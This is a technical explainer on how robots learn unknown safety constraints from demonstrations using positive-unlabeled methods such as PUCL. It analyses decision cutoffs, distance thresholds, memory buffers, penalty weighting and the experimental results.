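The memory-replay paper lists cutoffs of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for its three tasks. Peng and Billard explain cutoffs through f. A more concrete interpretation, which is not in their papers, follows from their printed loss. Since ζ = D/(D + P), a cutoff of 0.2 makes a patch infeasible once the policy visits it at least four times as often as the expert does (P ≥ 4D). If the expert spends 5 of every 1,000 steps there, the policy has to spend at least 20 for the patch to be classified as infeasible.

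The same arithmetic puts a lower limit on f. Let a be the share of the policy's states that are feasible. The two data sets have equal weight, so for every unit of labeled feasible data there are a units of unlabeled feasible data, and

f = 1 / (1 + a).

Because a is at most 1, f is at least 0.5, so the corrected cutoff 0.5f is at least 0.25. The table shows what different cutoffs would require.

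| Cutoff | Implied f | Policy visits needed to forbid a patch, relative to the expert's | Implied share of policy states that are feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (naive) | 1 | 1 time | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 times | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 3 times | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 times | 150% (impossible) |

The cutoff of 0.3 is consistent with the theory if two thirds of the policy's states are feasible. A cutoff of 0.2 is a tuned value that the random-labeling argument cannot produce with this loss, whatever the policy does. It would require an f of 0.4, which would be possible if every sample had the same weight and the policy supplied more of them. For example, with 3,000 demonstrated states and 6,000 policy states, of which 4,500 were feasible, f would be 3,000/7,500, or 0.4. This loss divides each sum by its own count, so supplying more policy states does not lower f.

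A cutoff below the theoretical limit can still be useful. If the assumption held exactly, 0.2 would work as well as 0.25, since both lie between the two ideal outputs. When the assumption fails, the lower cutoff accepts feasible places that the policy visits up to four times as often as the expert. However, it may also accept forbidden states close to a demonstration, where the network's score is still above 0.2. If the network fits the data closely, no cutoff above 0 will correctly classify a feasible place that the expert never visits.

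The version of the paper whose title doesn't mention memory replay has an even lower cutoff for one task. Its text sets f to 0.4, but its list of settings gives a cutoff of 0.2 only for Point-Circle. The cutoff for Point-Obstacle is 0.05, which corresponds to an f of 0.1, far outside the possible range. The policy would have to visit a patch 19 times as often as the expert to reach that cutoff. Point-Obstacle is the task with the detour, where the random-labeling assumption fits worst.

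Peng and Billard also add a regularizer that raises scores across the whole state space, so that places neither robot visits count as feasible by default. Elkan and Noto point out that their derivation applies only to outputs that are accurate probabilities, and the regularizer distorts the outputs by design. This distortion can't justify the lower cutoffs, because correcting for raised scores would require a higher cutoff.

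Peng and Billard acknowledge in the PUCL paper that the random-labeling assumption may be unrealistic and limits the method to particular environments. Their second method relies on distance from the demonstrations instead.

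## Selecting infeasible examples by distance

PUCL, the second method, picks out the policy states most likely to be infeasible, then trains a classifier on those states and the demonstrations. It came out in August 2024, and Peng and Billard published the final version in the February 2025 issue of *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*. PUCL assumes separability, rather than that the expert and the policy divide their time in the same way, and it uses no label frequency or lowered cutoff.

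### What separability leaves open

Separability means that no state is both feasible and infeasible. Bekker and Davis use a slightly stricter definition, which requires that at least one function the learner can represent scores every positive example at or above some threshold and every negative example below it. The robot's constraint meets this definition almost by definition, since C\* is a fixed set of states. The main exception occurs when the feature map ψ turns a permitted state and a forbidden one into the same input.

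Separability is a weak assumption. It guarantees that a boundary exists, but it holds whether the forbidden region is 1 cm or 2 m from the demonstrations, so it gives no reason to expect that states far from the demonstrations are infeasible.

In the PU literature, that reason comes from a second assumption, called smoothness, that similar examples have similar probabilities of being positive. According to Bekker and Davis, smoothness lets a learner treat examples far from all the labeled ones as reliable negatives. *Automated Machine Learning for Positive-Unlabelled Learning* (2024) also bases this kind of two-step method on both assumptions, and *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) names smoothness and clustering.

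Smoothness implies that a state close to a demonstrated one is probably feasible. PUCL also needs distant states to be infeasible, and smoothness doesn't imply this, because the feasible region may be large and the expert may have crossed only a small part of it. For distance to work, the demonstrations have to pass near every feasible state that the policy visits. The policy filter makes this more plausible, since a policy that wanders through open space usually earns too little reward to pass. But a policy that violates a constraint by taking a shortcut also visits feasible states before and after the violation, and the expert may have had no reason to visit those.

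### The two steps

Let P be the set of states on the policy trajectories that passed the filter. For each state s in P, the learner computes the mean distance to the k nearest demonstrated states,

S_D(s) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖s − sᵢ‖, with i running from 1 to k,

where s₁ to s_k are those nearest states. Peng and Billard use values of k from 1 to 3. With k = 1, S_D is simply the distance to the closest demonstrated state. With a larger k, a state counts as close only if several demonstrated states are near it.

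Changing k also changes the scale of the distances. Suppose a demonstration follows a straight line with one recorded state every 5 cm. With k = 3, a state in the middle has an S_D of (0 + 5 + 5)/3, or 3.3 cm, even though the expert visited that exact state. The last state has an S_D of 5 cm. A threshold that works for k = 1 may therefore be too small for k = 3.

The reliable infeasible states are those whose distance is above the threshold d_r:

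R = {s ∈ P : S_D(s) > d_r}.

The learner then expands this set. From each policy trajectory τ, it adds the state nearest to the infeasible examples it already has,

R ← R ∪ {argmin S_R(s) over the states s on τ},

where S_R is the same mean distance, measured to the states in R instead of the demonstrations. The return argument explains why this makes sense. If every trajectory that beats the expert contains an infeasible state, every such trajectory should supply at least one infeasible example. With k = 1, a trajectory that already has a state in R adds nothing new, because that state is at distance zero. The expansion therefore only affects trajectories that stay within d_r of the demonstrations all the way.

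PU learning methods commonly expand the first set of negatives, though usually not the way PUCL does. According to *Automated Machine Learning for Positive-Unlabelled Learning*, many train a provisional classifier on the positives and the first negatives, then add the unlabeled examples it rates least likely to be positive. Unlike those methods, PUCL can use information about which states belong to the same trajectory.

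In the second step, the learner trains the constraint function on the demonstrated states and the infeasible examples, including some that a memory buffer has kept from earlier rounds. With N demonstrated states sᵢ and M infeasible examples sⱼ, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/(N + M)) [Σ log ζ(sᵢ) + Σ log(1 − ζ(sⱼ))].

The printed formula has a minus sign between the two sums. Minimizing the loss as printed would push the scores of the infeasible examples toward 1, and the loss would have no lower bound. The minus sign is almost certainly a typo, since Peng and Billard give the loss with the correct signs in their memory-replay paper.

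The learner leaves all other policy states out of training, so a region that both the expert and the policy visit normally supplies only positive examples. With the naive classifier and MECL, such a region supplied conflicting examples from both classes.

Peng and Billard claim that PUCL, unlike earlier methods, will not mistakenly classify demonstrations as infeasible. This fairly describes the distance cut, because with k = 1 a demonstrated state has an S_D of zero, which cannot exceed d_r. But the claim is too strong as a guarantee about the fitted network. The expansion can add a policy state right beside a demonstration, and a network whose output changes gradually may then give the demonstration a low score too.

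PUCL's new loss also gives every example equal weight, whereas the first method gave the set of demonstrations and the set of policy states equal total weight. With 1,000 demonstrated states and 4,000 infeasible ones, the infeasible examples have four times the total weight of the demonstrations. This may move the boundary toward the demonstrations where the two sets are close together, but it matters little where they are far apart, because a flexible network can fit both.

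### The threshold and the expert's clearance

Suppose an obstacle fills the space below y = 0.20, and the robot may touch its edge but not enter it. The expert moves along the line y = 0.25. The recorded states are close together and k is 1, so a policy state at height y has a distance of 0.25 − y. The table shows which of six policy states the cut selects as infeasible.

| Policy state (y) | Distance S_D | True status | d_r = 0.12 | d_r = 0.05 | d_r = 0.03 |
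|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | infeasible | selected | selected | selected |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | infeasible | selected | selected | selected |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | infeasible | selected | selected | selected |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | infeasible | missed | selected | selected |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | feasible (edge) | left out | left out | wrongly selected |
| 0.22 | 0.03 | feasible | left out | left out | left out |

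With a threshold of 0.12, the cut selects only states below y = 0.13 and misses the strip from there to the obstacle's edge. With 0.03, it selects everything below 0.22, including the free strip between 0.20 and 0.22. Only 0.05, the expert's clearance from the obstacle, gives exactly the right labels. The learner can't measure this clearance because the edge's position is unknown.

A threshold that is too large leaves fewer infeasible examples for training, but all of them are correctly labeled. If the threshold is too small, it labels some feasible examples as infeasible, and the classifier cannot distinguish these false labels from correct ones.

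Even correct labels do not determine the boundary of the fitted constraint. With d_r = 0.05, the training data contain infeasible examples below 0.20, feasible ones at 0.25, and nothing in between, so the network's boundary can fall anywhere in that gap. A boundary halfway across, at 0.225, would forbid a free strip 0.025 wide. If d_r were 0.10, twice the clearance, the halfway boundary would fall on the obstacle's edge. This does not justify doubling the threshold, because nothing guarantees that a network will split the gap evenly. But the best threshold for labeling can differ from the best one for the final constraint, though both depend on the same unknown clearance.

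The threshold can vary considerably between tasks. With the same robot arm, Peng and Billard used 0.12 for a two-dimensional reaching task and 0.03 for a three-dimensional one.

### The cup again

The naive classifier would forbid twice as many states as it should on the straight path past the cup. Selecting states by their distance from the demonstration can be more accurate here. The path starts and ends at the same points as the demonstration and is farthest from it in the middle. The six infeasible states, from 35 to 60 cm, are between 11.1 and 14.2 cm from the demonstration. The farthest feasible states, at 30 and 65 cm, are 9.5 cm away, so any threshold between 9.5 and 11.1 cm selects exactly the six infeasible states.

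This threshold depends on the distance from the demonstration to the point where the policy crosses the boundary, which here is 10.3 cm. That distance differs from the expert's clearance, which is zero because the expert follows the edge of the circle. In the example with the straight edge, the two distances are the same. In general, a single threshold works only if every feasible state that the policy visits is closer to the demonstrations than every infeasible one.

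A different policy can therefore need a different threshold. Suppose d_r is 10 cm and a second path bends around the cup on the expert's side, passing 10 cm from the cup's center. This path is 97.1 cm long, shorter than the expert's 99.8 cm, and goes up to 5 cm inside the forbidden circle. But it is never more than about 5 cm from the demonstration, so the threshold selects none of its states.

The expansion is meant for this situation, but here it would choose the wrong state. Suppose the six infeasible states on the straight path are already in R. The point on the second path closest to any of them is 15.8 cm from the center of the cup, just outside the circle. The learner would label that feasible point as infeasible, while the states deeper inside the circle would not be used for training.

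The expansion also makes the policy filter more important. A legal trajectory that passes the filter by mistake contains no infeasible state, but the expansion still selects one of its states as infeasible. Suppose a demonstration goes around the left of the cup and an equally long legal path goes around the right. The filter's errors then cause false labels even if the distance threshold is very large, provided that another trajectory has put at least one state in R.

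The user could check the distance threshold without knowing the true constraint by setting aside one demonstration and measuring how far its states lie from the others. This adapts the spy technique, an older PU method that Bekker and Davis describe, which hides some labeled examples, called spies, among the unlabeled ones and accepts as reliable negatives only the examples that score lower than every spy. Suppose one expert touches the circle around the cup and another stays 20 cm from the cup's center on the same side. The second path is up to 5 cm from the first, so a threshold below 5 cm would label some of the second expert's states as infeasible, and the user would know it is too small. The check gives no upper limit on the threshold, and it is not very informative when there are only a few demonstrations or when they start in very different places.

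### States with mixed units

Distance is easy to interpret when a state is a position, since all its dimensions are in the same unit. The state of a walking robot also includes joint angles and speeds. Suppose its horizontal position typically varies by 0.2 m and the speed of a joint by 4 radians per second. Without rescaling, a speed difference of 1 radian per second counts twice as much as a position difference of 0.5 m, even though the speed difference is small for that joint and the position difference is large.

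Peng and Billard therefore standardize each dimension, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the distance no longer depends on the choice of units. If the standard deviations of position and speed are 0.2 and 4, the position difference becomes 2.5 and the speed difference 0.25.

The threshold d_r is hard to choose directly because distances are standardized, and few users know whether 2 standard deviations is a reasonable clearance across many dimensions. Peng and Billard instead run the policy without the unknown constraint, rank its states by distance from the demonstrations, and treat a chosen percentage, starting from the farthest, as infeasible. In an 18-dimensional task, they guessed that about 80% of the unconstrained policy's states were infeasible, which gave a d_r of 2.6.

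The recipe replaces the original unknown with the percentage of states that are infeasible, which may be easier to guess. Guessing it still requires some prior knowledge of the constraint, but not of its shape. On the straight path past the cup, six of 20 states are infeasible, so a guess of 30% selects exactly those six. A guess of 10% selects only the two in the middle. A guess of 50% selects all six plus four feasible states, and a guess of 80% selects all six plus ten feasible states. Even the correct percentage selects the right states only if the infeasible states are the most distant ones.

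The learner should take the percentage from the unconstrained policy and then keep d_r fixed. If it recalculated the threshold every round, it would label 80% of the states infeasible even after the policy had learned to obey the constraint perfectly.

Standardization also gives every dimension equal weight, but some constraints depend on only one, like the rule in MECL's tests that a walking robot must stay out of x < −3. With 18 dimensions, k = 1 and a threshold of 2.6, a state that differs from a demonstrated one only by 2 standard deviations in x has a distance of 2, so it isn't selected even if that difference puts it past the limit. Another state might have the same x as a demonstrated one and differ by 0.65 standard deviations in each of the other 17 dimensions. Its distance is √17 × 0.65, or about 2.7, so it is selected even though it breaks no rule. Users who know which dimensions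 are relevant could solve this by measuring distance only in those.

### Selecting by density

The distance rule is not new. The survey by Bekker and Davis describes an earlier method that ranks unlabeled examples by their distance to the k nearest positives and takes the most distant ones as negatives. It also describes a generative method that fits a probability model to the positives and takes the unlabeled examples that are least likely under the model as negatives, until there are as many negatives as labeled positives.

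Peng and Billard tried a version of the generative idea called GPUCL. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the expert's states. It then takes the policy states with the lowest probability under this model as the infeasible examples. The second step is the same as in PUCL.

Density may have an advantage over plain distance because it adjusts to the spread of the data. For example, the experts' paths might vary by 20 cm in an open area and by 1 cm in a narrow passage. A state 5 cm from them would then be normal in the open area but suspicious in the passage, while a fixed d_r treats both cases the same.

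But the model has to learn these spreads from very little data. GPUCL performed worse than PUCL in the two reaching tasks, which had four and ten demonstrations. Peng and Billard suggest that it was hard to fit a good model with so few demonstrations.

A single bell-shaped cluster would fit the cup demonstration poorly. Its density is highest at the average of the data, and the average position on the 99.8 cm demonstration is 7.9 cm from the center of the cup, well inside the forbidden circle. The model would therefore assign a higher density to a forbidden point than to any state the expert visited. More clusters would follow the path better, but each would have fewer states from which to estimate its shape.

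### Discarding states surrounded by safe ones

A rule from autonomous racing works in the opposite direction, first treating every doubtful state as unsafe and then discarding those that are probably safe. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) developed it for a simulated race car, using both successful and failed runs. All states on a successful run are safe, but so are many on a failed run, since the car may have driven well until its last corner.

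A state is safe here if the car can still reach its goal from it without a violation. A feasible state can therefore be unsafe, for example when the car is still on the track but going too fast to make the next turn.

To find the safe states on failed runs, the method takes each state x and collects the known safe states within a radius ρ. It then forms their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. On a flat surface, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. If x lies inside the hull, the method removes it from the unsafe examples. In symbols, it removes x if

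x ∈ conv(D₊ ∩ B_ρ(x)),

where D₊ is the set of known safe states and B_ρ(x) is the ball of radius ρ around x.

Cao and colleagues prove that a state removed in this way is at most ρ outside the safe region. If the safe region is convex within that radius, the state is inside the region and the removal is correct. Without this local convexity, the choice of ρ is critical, because a large ρ can also remove unsafe states that lie in inward bends of the region's boundary. If ρ is too small, the method finds too few neighbors and safe states keep their unsafe label. They recommend reducing ρ as the known safe states become denser.

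Local convexity fails around an obstacle. Suppose safe demonstrations densely cover everything outside the 15 cm circle around the cup. A straight line between two safe points on the edge of the circle cuts through the forbidden region. With a ρ of 5 cm, the rule would remove correct infeasible examples up to 0.9 cm inside the circle. With 10 cm, it would remove them up to 3.8 cm inside, and with 15 cm it would remove all of them.

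With only one demonstration, the rule has the opposite problem. For a ρ of 20 cm, the hull of the states on the expert's path past the cup is so narrow that it contains none of the 18 doubtful states on the straight path. They would all keep their infeasible label, as they do with the naive classifier.

Cao and colleagues trained a racing controller that used only camera images and speed measurements as input. Within 80 training epochs it completed 50 laps in a row, while the plain imitation method never got past 10. This comparison doesn't show how much the hull rule contributed, because their full method also penalizes the controller for actions that a learned model predicts will lead to unsafe states.

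Whether the hull rule or the distance rule is right depends on what lies between the demonstrations. Suppose two experts move along parallel lines 30 cm apart, and a policy state lies midway between them. With d_r at 10 cm, PUCL's cut selects the state as infeasible, while the hull rule with a ρ of 20 cm discards it as probably safe. The state is safe if the table is empty there and infeasible if a cup stands between the lines, but its position is the same in both cases, so no rule based on position alone can decide. Returns can help, because a detour to the midline of an empty table would not normally earn a higher return than the experts, and PUCL's filter would remove it before the learner measured any distance. Zhang and colleagues use returns more directly, selecting infeasible examples by higher return instead of by distance.

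## Alternating between policy and constraint

The unlabeled examples depend on the policy, so both of Peng and Billard's methods alternate between training a policy against the current constraint function and retraining the constraint function on the new policy's behavior.

### One round of PUCL

PUCL starts with random weights in both networks and an empty memory buffer. Each round has six steps:

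1. Update the policy for a fixed number of steps, so that it earns more reward while avoiding the states that the constraint function currently forbids.
2. Run the policy from the starting point of each demonstration.
3. Discard trajectories that fail the policy filter, which compares their returns with those of the matching demonstrations.
4. Select infeasible examples by their distance from the demonstrations and expand the set.
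5. Retrain the constraint function on the demonstrations, the new infeasible examples and the contents of the memory buffer.
6. Store the new infeasible examples in the buffer.

In the example of the arm and the cup, suppose the threshold is 10 cm and the constraint function forbids nothing at first. In the first round, the policy takes the straight 95 cm path, and the distance rule selects the six infeasible states in the middle. The network then forbids a patch around them. If this patch reaches 5 cm past the straight line on the side away from the demonstration, the shortest way past it in the second round runs along that edge. This path is 95.7 cm long, which is still shorter than the expert's 99.8 cm path, and it also crosses the circle. It provides six infeasible states from a part of the circle that the first round missed.

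The new path follows the edge of the patch because the shortest way around an obstacle touches the obstacle. Peng and Billard say the main advantage of alternating is that new trajectories fall mostly near the current boundary, where additional examples improve it most.

Chou and colleagues' original method instead generates all its trajectories at the start, by sampling evenly from those that beat the expert. Peng and Billard consider this more stable but less efficient, because a single batch has to be diverse enough to cover the whole forbidden region. Kim, Swamy and colleagues point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) that sampling evenly is also hard in high-dimensional problems, while an alternating method only needs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

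Alternating can also miss shortcuts. A policy that has settled on one good route from each start reveals one shortcut at a time, so a second may stay hidden until the constraint function blocks the first. If training ends before then, the second remains unblocked.

### Constraint forgetting

A network can lose what it learned in an earlier iteration. Peng and Billard call this constraint forgetting and illustrate it with a rectangular obstacle. In the first iteration, the policy cuts through the left part of the rectangle, and the network learns to forbid that part. The policy then moves elsewhere, so the second iteration has no data from the left part. Because all of the network's outputs depend on the same weights, fitting the new data can also change the scores on the left, where no examples keep them low. By the third iteration, the policy and the demonstrations almost overlap. The same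 states now count as both feasible and infeasible, so the network changes largely at random, even in areas it had already learned to forbid.

Methods that forbid states one at a time, such as Scobee and Sastry's, don't have this problem because they never allow a state again after forbidding it.

PUCL avoids the conflict over shared states, but without a memory buffer it could lose the constraint it has learned. Once the policy obeys the true constraint, few or none of its trajectories should earn more reward than the expert's, so there may be no new infeasible examples. The demonstrations would then be the only training data, and the loss would be lowest for a network that gives every state a score of 1.

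MECL has no memory buffer, and Peng and Billard observed it forgetting in Point-Obstacle, the task with the detour. At iteration 18, MECL had found most of the forbidden region. By iteration 26, the policy was close to the demonstrations, and the conflicting updates had erased part of that region. At iteration 30, the policy had shifted to the left and was violating the true constraint. This was a single training run, so it shows that forgetting can happen but not how often.

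Anwar and colleagues limit how much the constraint function can change within one iteration. They estimate how far the old policy differs from the one that the new constraint implies, and stop updating the constraint function once that estimate exceeds a preset value. However, this limit doesn't bring back an area that the network has forgotten.

Another remedy would be a policy that tries several routes at once, so that each iteration covers more of the space. Peng and Billard note that this is difficult and that the usual Gaussian noise in a policy's actions isn't enough, so they store old examples instead.

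### What the memory buffer keeps

In the first method, the learner takes the policy states it has just classified as infeasible, ranks them by score and adds the lowest-scoring fraction, 1/N_m, to a buffer. Peng and Billard set N_m to 2 in Point-Circle, 3 in Point-Obstacle and 5 in Ant-Wall, where a simulated ant-like robot must stay out of the region x < −3. If an iteration of Point-Obstacle produces 300 such states, the learner stores 100 of them. Peng and Billard don't store whole trajectories because that could make the forbidden region too large and would take more memory and computation. PUCL stores all the infeasible examples from each round without ranking them by score.

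Stored states also change the label frequency f, which determines the first method's cutoff. Suppose the current policy contributes 1,000 states, all feasible, so f is 0.5 and the corrected cutoff is 0.25. If 3,000 stored infeasible states join the unlabeled set, only a quarter of the set is feasible, so f rises to 0.8 and the corrected cutoff to 0.4. Peng and Billard list one fixed cutoff for each task.

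To test the buffer, they ran the first method with and without it, five times each, on all three tasks. The buffer helped most clearly in Point-Obstacle, where the IoU without it kept oscillating from about 2 million training steps onward. One would expect this oscillation if the network kept losing and relearning parts of the region. The buffer made little difference in Ant-Wall, probably because the boundary there is so simple. The PUCL paper has no run without a buffer, so it doesn't show how much PUCL gains from storing everything.

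The buffer also keeps mislabeled states. On the second path past the cup, the 10 cm threshold selects ten states, but only six are inside the circle. The other four are harmless, yet they go into the buffer and count as infeasible in every later round. The loop has no step that removes them, and a later policy passing safely through the same places wouldn't correct their labels, because only demonstrated states count as feasible.

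The number of feasible examples stays fixed while the buffer grows. Since PUCL's loss weights all examples equally, accumulated mistakes near a demonstration can eventually outweigh it.

The first method stores only the lowest-scoring states, but this doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes, because those states may include harmless ones that only the policy visits.

Gaurav also reuses earlier policies, but uses a density model to identify trajectories that resemble the expert's and gives them little or no weight. This makes the learner less likely to penalize places the expert has shown to be safe, but the learner may still penalize harmless places the expert never visited.

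### Training the policy with a penalty

PUCL can obtain its policy by constrained reinforcement learning. Peng and Billard subtract a penalty from the reward in every forbidden state,

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − w_p c(s, a),

where c is 1 if the constraint function's score is at or below the cutoff and 0 otherwise. They then train the policy on r′ with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A state that scores 0.6 costs nothing, whereas in Anwar and colleagues' version it would cost 0.4.

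The weight w_p determines whether the robot can earn more reward by breaking the constraint. Suppose the learned region matches the circle around the cup. The straight path is 4.8 cm shorter than the expert's and has six states inside the circle, so the robot earns more by taking it if w_p is below 0.8. If w_p is too high, the penalty can dominate training and the policy may earn less reward than it could. Peng and Billard used fixed weights between 0.2 and 1.0 in their first paper, depending on the task.

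In PUCL, the weight adjusts automatically by a rule from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. Let J be the policy's average cost, here the number of forbidden steps per trajectory, and b the highest cost allowed. The traditional Lagrangian method raises the weight in proportion to J − b at each update, so the weight reflects the running total of past violations. Engineers call this integral control. It reacts late, because the total keeps growing until the violations are back within the limit. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term for the current violation and a derivative term for any increase since the last update:

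w_p = max(0, K_P (J − b) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J − J_prev)).

Here I is the running total of J − b, which the rule resets to zero whenever it would become negative, and J_prev is the previous cost. The user chooses the three gains K. The table shows the weights for an invented sequence of costs, with a limit of 2, all gains set to 0.1 and a cost of 2 before the first update.

| Update | Forbidden steps per trajectory | Weight with the integral term only | Weight with all three terms |
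|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

With only the integral term, the weight is still rising at the third update, although the violations have started to fall. With all three terms, the weight responds sooner and starts to fall as soon as the violations do.

Stooke and colleagues found that the traditional method overshot or oscillated in most of their simulated environments, and that the proportional term damped the oscillations. Their tests used a known, fixed constraint, whereas PUCL's constraint function changes every round, so the right weight changes too. If the limit is zero, as a hard constraint would suggest, the running total can never fall because the cost is never negative, so only the other two terms can lower the weight.

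Another weakness of Lagrangian methods is that they converge on average, but the latest policy may not. In practice, it often switches between obeying the constraint and maximizing reward, as Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues point out in *ReLOAD* (2023). This could affect PUCL because it samples trajectories only from the latest policy. If that policy is overly cautious, all its trajectories may fail the filter, in which case the round adds no new examples.

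### Modulating a velocity

If the robot's commands are velocities, PUCL can do without a trained policy. Dynamical-system modulation takes a nominal velocity that ignores the constraint and changes its direction and speed near the forbidden region. PUCL's version follows Huber, Billard and Slotine (2019), in *Avoidance of Convex and Concave Obstacles with Convergence ensured through Contraction*. For a goal s_g, the nominal velocity is f(s) = −(s − s_g), which points straight at the goal. The policy is then

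π(s) = M(s) f(s), with M(s) = E(s) D(s) E(s)⁻¹.

The first column of E is the direction of the line between the robot and a reference point inside the forbidden region. The other columns are tangent to the region's boundary, which PUCL finds from the gradient of the constraint function. D is a diagonal matrix that rescales the velocity in each of these directions. Its entries are

λ₁ = 1 − 1/Γ toward or away from the reference point, and λ₂ = … = λₙ = 1 + 1/Γ along the boundary,

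where Γ measures how far the robot is from the boundary. Peng and Billard calculate it from the network's output:

Γ(s) = 1 + 10 (ζ(s) − 0.5)^0.2.

At an output of 0.5, Γ is 1 and λ₁ is 0, so the robot has no velocity toward the obstacle. At an output of 0.9, Γ is about 9.33 and λ₁ is about 0.89.

Suppose the nominal velocity is 6 cm/s toward the obstacle and 8 cm/s along its surface, and the two directions are perpendicular. At an output of 0.9, these become 5.4 and 8.9 cm/s. At the boundary they become 0 and 16 cm/s, so the robot moves faster next to the obstacle than it would in open space. *Avoiding Dense and Dynamic Obstacles in Enclosed Spaces* (Huber, Slotine and Billard, 2021) explains that the formula imitates an incompressible fluid, which speeds up as it flows around an object. That paper adds a friction term that slows the robot near surfaces and a repulsion term that keeps it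 farther away, neither of which is in PUCL's formula.

Huber and colleagues (2019) prove that a robot starting outside an obstacle never enters it. In PUCL, the obstacle is the region the network forbids, so the guarantee covers only the learned constraint, as Peng and Billard state. If the network misses a 5 cm strip along the edge of the true circle, the robot can travel through that strip without violating the guarantee. Crossing it is useful during training because it can provide new infeasible examples, but it is dangerous once the robot is in use.

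The proof also assumes that Γ has a continuous gradient, but the exponent of 0.2 in PUCL's formula makes the slope infinite at the boundary. At an output of 0.501, the robot keeps 72% of its velocity toward the obstacle, so most of the slowing happens in a very thin layer next to the boundary. With the original formula, a robot heading straight for the boundary slows down in proportion to the remaining distance and never quite reaches it. With PUCL's formula, it reaches the boundary in finite time, and a controller that updates its commands at intervals could overshoot.

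A second theorem in the 2019 paper guarantees that the robot will reach its goal if the obstacle is star-shaped, meaning that some point inside it can be joined to every point on the boundary by a straight line that stays inside the obstacle. The theorem excludes robots that start directly behind the reference point on the line to the goal. The cup example is this case if the reference point is the center of the cup. The velocity then has no component along the boundary for the modulation to increase, so the arm stops at the edge of the forbidden region. Moving the reference point to one side solves this. Peng and Billard state the star-shape condition for the true constraint, but the modulation uses the learned region, which may have several pieces or deep hollows even if the true obstacle is star-shaped.

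Modulation is faster than constrained reinforcement learning, taking about 5 minutes of training instead of 13 in one of Peng and Billard's tasks, but it doesn't look for the path with the highest return. A modulated path could cross the true forbidden region and still be longer than the demonstration. Even a filter that works correctly would then discard the path, and the learner would miss the violation.

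### Convergence and stopping

PUCL and MECL both stop after a preset number of rounds, without checking whether the constraint has stopped changing. They could instead stop when no trajectory passes the filter, since the return comparison then gives no further evidence of violations. But a badly trained policy could also produce no passing trajectories, so this rule might end training too early.

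Peng and Billard don't prove that their loop converges. No one else seems to have published an analysis of it, although work from 2025 or 2026 may contain one. For related methods, *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its policy updates converge when the number of actions is finite, and *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives guarantees for an algorithm with its own exploration strategy.

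Kim and colleagues come closer to analyzing a whole loop. They describe constraint learning as a game in which one player maximizes reward under the current constraint and the other picks the constraint that best separates the expert from all the policies so far. They prove that at least one of the learned constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's expected violation of the true constraint exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T, where T is the number of steps and ε̄ is the second player's average regret, or how much worse its choices were on average than the best fixed choice in hindsight. This excess approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

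The proof assumes a convex set of possible constraints that includes the true one, and neural networks generally don't form such a set. The proof also doesn't identify which round produced the good constraint. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the constraint that performs best on validation data, whereas PUCL's algorithm ends with the one from the last round.

Gaurav proves that a similar loop converges to a policy that produces the same trajectories as the expert. The proof assumes that every optimization step is exact, that the algorithm keeps a record of all earlier policies, and that only one policy achieves the expert's return. Gaurav's practical algorithm uses approximations, so it loses this guarantee, though it still converged in experiments. Even the exact version may not recover the true constraint, because it matches the expert by making every other policy infeasible, including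 safe ones.

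## Results in navigation, manipulation and locomotion

The evidence for both PU methods is experimental, since there is no proof that the loop finds the true constraint. Peng and Billard tested the first method on three tasks and PUCL on two reaching tasks. They then used PUCL in a task with cups to see whether a learned constraint still works when the starts and goals change. The main baseline was MECL.

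| Method | Task | What the true constraint forbids | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method | Point-Circle | everything beyond walls at x = −6 and x = 6 | 20 |
| First method | Point-Obstacle | an obstacle made of a rectangle and a circle | 6 |
| First method | Ant-Wall | everything beyond a wall at x = −3 | 45 |
| PUCL | 2D reaching | an obstacle made of two joined ellipses | 4 |
| PUCL | 3D reaching | tall cylinders | 10 |
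| PUCL | Cups | a group of four tall cylinders | 19 |

The experts were simulated agents that knew the true constraint and maximized the same reward that the learner used. The assumption that the learner knows the expert's reward therefore held exactly, which it rarely would if a person guided the arm.

Repeated runs of a task differed only in the initial weights of the networks. The spread between runs shows how much a result depends on those weights, but not how much it depends on which paths the expert took. With only four or six demonstrations, the choice of paths could easily matter more.

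### Two point robots and an ant

The first method's tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in reinforcement learning research. In Point-Circle, the state is the robot's position and heading, and the robot controls its speed and turning rate. The reward at each step is

r = (y Δx − x Δy) / [ρ (1 + |ρ − 10|)],

where Δx and Δy are the changes in position during the step and ρ is the distance from the center. The numerator divided by ρ is the robot's clockwise speed around the center. The remaining factor lowers the reward as the robot strays from the circle of radius 10.

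At its top speed of 0.25, the robot receives a reward of 0.25 per step on the circle. If it instead moves down along the wall at x = 6, it is 4 units inside the circle when level with the center, and receives only 0.05 there. Obeying the walls therefore reduces the reward so much that a policy that ignores them exceeds the demonstrations' return by far more than the filter's 5% margin. This makes the task favorable for a method based on returns.

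Point-Obstacle penalizes distance from the target and gives a bonus of 0.1 within 0.3 of it. The obstacle in the memory-replay paper is a rectangle joined to a circle, which a union of boxes can only approximate. The six demonstrations have 175 steps each, or 1,050 states. They all pass the obstacle on the right because a known wall blocks the left, so the learner has no examples of safe states on the left.

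On both point-robot tasks, with five runs each, the first method had a higher IoU, fewer violations and less variation between runs than MECL. Peng and Billard present these results as learning curves without stating final scores, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

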